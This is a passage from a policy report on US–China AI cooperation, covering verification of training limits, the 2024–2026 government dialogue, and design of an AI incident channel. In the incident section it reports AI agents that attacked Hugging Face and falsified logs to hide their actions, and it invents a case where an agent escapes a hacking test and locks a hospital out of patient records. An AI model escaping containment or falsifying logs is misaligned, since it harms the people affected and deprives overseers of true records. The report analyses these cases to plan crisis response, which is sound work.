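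Copying can defeat a limit on computing, because a developer that starts from stolen weights or trains on another model's outputs (distillation) doesn't have to repeat the original training. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation and said Beijing was probably aware of it. China rejected the charge as "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Checking the starting weights of a declared run would expose a simple copy. Distillation is harder to detect, because the run can begin from random weights and the borrowed material is in the data. Chips might one day keep a model encrypted so that it runs only on approved hardware, but this wouldn't protect weights that someone has already copied or published.

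Sceptics also have reason to cite China's record on inspections. In 2021 it refused to give a World Health Organization team raw data on early COVID-19 patients, and it later rejected a plan for further work that included laboratory audits. But China admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has opened some civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The health team had no legal right to the data, while the chemical and nuclear inspectors work under agreements that define what they may see. The United States is wary of inspectors too, and its law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. China's record suggests that it might accept narrow inspections written into a treaty but would probably refuse any improvised after an accident.

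An agreement to limit only the very largest training runs could probably be checked eventually, if both governments admitted inspectors and tracked chips, but the technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around chip and sensor checks until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips inside monitored sites, partly because inspectors could shut down a whole site as a last resort, but they do not examine how the two governments would check each other's enforcement. A limit low enough to cover small models would be much harder to check, and so would a promise about how armed forces use models they already have.

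### What an institute could do without a treaty

Institutes can do some of this work now, but most of what would convince a suspicious government needs a formal agreement.

| Claim | What an institute could do now | What needs an agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|
| About a model | Ask the developer for a fingerprint of the model it tested; run confidential tests with willing companies | Routine tests of closed frontier models in a facility that both sides guard |
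| About computing use | Estimate it from published details; practise re-running small training runs | Chip tracking, inspectors, sensors and searches for undeclared sites |
| About conduct | Monitor public products and ask about apparent violations | Continuous records from large clusters and legal protection for whistleblowers |

It is often easy to make a rough estimate of the computing used to train a model. For most language models, the number of training operations is about six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Such an estimate can expose a claim that makes no sense, but it is only as reliable as the developer's figures, and it leaves out failed experiments and other models that helped with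 the training.

Neither country's institute could confirm its own companies' claims. No American federal law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Chinese regulators have more power because they can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that China's rules don't provide for independent evaluators to work inside laboratories on a continuing basis. Amodei has proposed such evaluators for American companies. If both countries had them, each government could at least have a claim confirmed before passing it on.

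Research on verification, one of the safer subjects for joint work, needs no treaty either. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States develop the technology now, so that it exists if governments ever need it. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes a similar case, though the company provided the sensing equipment for the H200 measurements and would benefit from more such work. The blogger tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the British government should build on UK AISI's success. Chinese researchers are interested too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a study by Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn political goals into claims that the two countries could check, and how to develop the tools in a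 way that both would trust.

The British institute and Shanghai AI Lab could start with a contest in which each trains a small model on public data, secretly falsifies a few segments of the training record, and challenges the other to find them. Neither would have to reveal a valuable model or a dangerous test. They would learn how often the method misses falsified records and how often it flags genuine ones, which governments would need to know before relying on it in a treaty.

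## The US–China government dialogue, 2024 to 2026

Only governments can admit inspectors to data centres or promise to answer each other's warnings. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and more than two years passed before they held another round. They have since agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, but they have said very little about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

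### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led a team of foreign-policy experts who were poorly matched with the technical experts on the American side.

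The two sides also had different agendas. The Americans wanted to compare approaches to the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on governance. The Chinese delegation probably included nobody who could explain how Chinese laboratories test for biological risks.

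That August the two governments said they would arrange a second round at an appropriate time, but they never did. Biden had left the presidential race by then, and Beijing had little reason to make promises to an administration with five months left. Washington tightened its chip controls again in December, and Trump's team did not resume the talks when it took office in January 2025.

Biden and Xi did agree on one point before then, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise probably required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning otherwise, and nobody can verify it. But China had suspended arms control talks with the United States four months earlier, so any joint statement on nuclear weapons was an achievement. The statement also clearly specified which decision it covered and who must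 make it.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, but TNW noted that no signed text on AI followed. The leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formally create one. Specialists whom DigiChina consulted, in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how useful the new channels for consultation would be.

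But there was already pressure in Washington for tighter technology controls on China. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report on 14 May, while the leaders were meeting, warning that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap with American ones to a few months through distillation and loopholes in export controls. A House committee had also advanced a bill to bring allies into line with American limits on chipmaking equipment.

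The dialogue began in New York that September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy. Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs run the new talks, whereas diplomats and security officials handled the ones in Geneva.

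Xi then came to Washington and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump resisted, and had written before they met that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On 26 September, both governments still announced the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

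### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the next stage of the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. This is the closest either government has come to describing the work of an AI safety institute as a subject for official talks.

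Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China described the talks as positive and constructive and reported a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI.

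Bessent's account can be read in several ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the last version but break the first. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, the standard that Biden and Xi set for nuclear weapons.

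Trump's claim about guardrails has better support, at least as a record of what he said. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing "at least on a minimal basis", according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters. When NBC asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. At the White House on 20 November he went further, telling reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He gave no details or date. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that he had also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit. That position would allow a deal between the two presidents but not the United Nations role that Beijing prefers.

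The two governments planned the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Preparations were again part of the trade consultations, and officials had met online and in person to discuss the agenda and participants. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place.

### Two sets of texts

The American and Chinese accounts agree that the dialogue and the channel exist, but not on much of the detail.

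| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue; the White House says both leaders agreed to the term | China-US AI Dialogue |
| What the channel is for | Incidents that could threaten national security, or "serious incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Xi called in general terms for better communication to prevent security risks |
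| Military AI | Humans involved in military decisions, or in major ones | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails" | Greater cooperation on AI |

The disagreement over what to call AI is mostly harmless. Trump told reporters that Xi likes his term, but the Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in the Straits Times, found the September statements otherwise similar.

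The differing descriptions of the channel could cause trouble. If an AI agent copied a few files from a university, that would certainly be an AI incident, but it might not threaten anyone's national security. Beijing could expect a call that Washington saw no reason to make, and then interpret the silence as concealment. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether the text defines an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

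On military AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed Bessent's version beside the words that Xinhua attributed to Xi, which do not mention armed forces. Xi speaks of human control over AI in general, and the phrase appears throughout Chinese policy. He may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but American officials would be unwise to rely on it until China confirms it in its own words.

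### What the dialogue has survived

Twelve days before Bessent met He, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, according to The Straits Times. China denied the accusation but still went to New York. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, expected the dialogue to take up distillation only after the two sides had built more trust.

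On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still broke with decades of protocol by greeting Trump at the airport.

So the talks have continued through three quarrels in three months, which the Geneva talks could not do. One reason may be that Beijing wants something from them besides AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and sees Trump as its best chance of doing so. Another is that neither side has yet had to give anything up, which makes it easy to keep attending.

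The dialogue will soon face harder tests. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, either side could use it as leverage. A Chinese negotiator might postpone a session to protest against a tariff, or an American might offer one in exchange for soybean purchases. Sheehan proposed keeping safety talks separate to avoid this kind of bargaining, as did MacCarthy and Schonander.

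The trade track has advantages. He Lifeng has far more authority than the diplomat who led the Chinese side in Geneva, and the trade teams have met often enough to know each other. Bessent's position is odder, because his department helped draft the November chip curbs and he argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He told CNBC that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of the military understanding, but it is harder to believe of an exchange on testing models, since better tests help developers build better models.

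### Neither government wants to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. To Beijing this looks like a proposal for China to stop while it is behind. Chinese officials say they take safety seriously but object to measures that would prevent their companies from catching up. Chen told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

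Neither the White House nor Beijing wants a slowdown, so they have nothing to negotiate about the pace of development. Trump and Xi have found it convenient to talk about control without limiting what their companies build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than September's modest results. He argues that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. McGuire is probably right about treaties and limits. His argument applies less to a warning system, because a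 country can warn a rival about an accident without falling behind.

Sun Chenghao of CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, makes that case from the Chinese side. He argues that the notification system could become the first US–China mechanism for managing an AI crisis, and that it requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other's intentions. CISS has an interest in dialogue, but the logic is sound on this point, since ships from hostile navies use the same distress signals.

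### Who would do the work

The Geneva talks went badly partly because the wrong people attended. Sheehan suggests that specialists can judge in conversation whether the other side has done serious work on a risk, but this only helps if both sides send specialists. In its roadmap, the Asia Society found no body clearly responsible for frontier evaluations on either side, but several bodies already do related work.

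| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the dialogue | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Receiving reports of cyberattacks | CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team |
| Regulating developers | No single federal regulator | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries |
| Testing models | CAISI | CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, among others |
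| Passing diplomatic messages | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Managing a military crisis | Defense Department | Defence ministry and the Central Military Commission |

Treasury has no laboratory for testing AI models, so if Bessent's exchange on testing goes ahead, another agency will have to explain to Chinese officials how American testers design an evaluation and decide when to stop it. CAISI is the obvious choice because its staff have already tested the Chinese models that their Chinese counterparts would want to discuss.

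It is unclear whether CAISI will take part. Its brief treats China as an adversary, and it is a small institute. It could supply two or three people for a delegation but could hardly staff a 24-hour phone line.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. He said that each government must first have a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. China is closer to having such a system because it already requires some incident reporting. CAISI could contribute most to the agreement on severity, by helping to write a scale that both governments can apply to the same event.

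On the Chinese side, CnAISDA's members could discuss testing, but an emergency call should go to CNCERT.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American developer is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent escapes from the test environment. It reaches a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out of their patient records. It is three in the afternoon in Washington and four in the morning in China. (The case is invented, but Chan gives an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital as an example of what the channel should cover.)

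The hospital notices first, when its screens stop working. CNCERT's analysts trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia, but a criminal gang, an American spy agency or an escaped agent could be using them. The developer's own records are better evidence, but only if they are accurate and somebody checks them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. The answer may also come too late for the hospital. OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

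Once the developer realises what has happened, the next step is to tell Washington, but no general federal rule requires it to, and its lawyers will worry about admitting to a break-in abroad. If it does report, officials must decide whether the event is serious enough for a call. A hospital losing access to its patient records would meet almost any threshold. If the agent had only looked at the appointment system and left, officials would have to call under Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, but not under Chan's, serious physical or economic harm.

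The Americans then have to contact the right people. He Lifeng's office could reach China's leaders, but its staff know more about tariffs than malware. CNCERT could start cleaning the hospital's network within minutes, but it could not stop the security services from preparing a response. The Americans should therefore send the technical details to CNCERT and a short political message to the leadership at the same time. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would involve the two presidents quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or equally critical systems.

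The caller should disclose enough to help the hospital and to show that this is not an attack:

- An American company's agent is responsible, and no government agency sent it.
- The agent entered at a stated time and is using these network addresses.
- The developer has, or has not, managed to stop it.
- These steps should restore the records.

The caller does not need to reveal how the company trained the model or what the test contained. The software flaw that let the agent in is harder to handle. The hospital needs to know about it, but American hospitals may have the same flaw, and China's intelligence agencies could learn of it from CNCERT. If the software's maker can issue a fix within hours, the caller could wait for that. Otherwise, someone in Washington has to weigh the risk to patients in Chengdu against the risk to American networks. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend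 on how well it protects sensitive information, and he must have information like this in mind.

Beijing may not believe such an explanation, since a government whose spies had been caught would also say that a machine did it by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, said of the OpenAI incidents that it's unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The developer's original logs would help, especially if the company had taken a digital fingerprint of them before anyone asked for them, so that any later changes could be detected.

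The case is different when the hospital is in Ohio and the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone in the world could be operating it. Z.ai could not switch it off and might know less about the attack than the hospital does. Chinese officials could truthfully say they do not know who is responsible, and Americans would probably take this for evasion. If the agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory's own test, the officials would know more but might need permission from senior leaders to admit it.

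### Why calls go unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried written text, which is harder to misunderstand than an interpreted conversation, and operators tested it every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the two leaders used it to explain their intentions and the movements of American warships.

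The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. American diplomats had similar trouble in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance plane near Hainan. In February 2023, hours after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that such calls went unanswered.

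The equipment was not to blame in any of these cases. A Chinese duty officer has little to gain and much to lose by speaking before the leadership has decided what happened. Silence can also be a deliberate way to express anger and avoid seeming to accept the caller's version of events. Americans can fail to answer too, for instance if nobody at Treasury is on duty at night or a new official has just taken over. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director in November after a series of technical failures.

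An escaped AI agent gives Beijing a stronger reason to answer a call. The embassy had already been bombed when Clinton called, so Jiang lost little by waiting. An agent in a hospital's network may still be doing damage, and the caller may know how to stop it. But a call only helps if the message reaches someone who can act on it without first asking permission.

The channel should therefore carry written messages that require no political reply. CNCERT could act on a list of network addresses while the Chinese government was still deciding whether to object. American and Russian centres for reducing nuclear risk, which opened in 1988, handled thousands of routine notifications about missiles and inspections in this way, so their staff did not have to learn the format during a crisis. Sun wants a similar system for AI, with named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and a procedure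 for emergencies.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts that creating such a mechanism is the main difficulty. He asks whether anyone will use it effectively, and he points out that the plan leaves out companies, which will usually have the facts first. Regular drills could help expose both problems before an emergency. Once a month, one side could send the other an invented incident, prepared with a developer's help, and see whether anyone acknowledges it within the hour.
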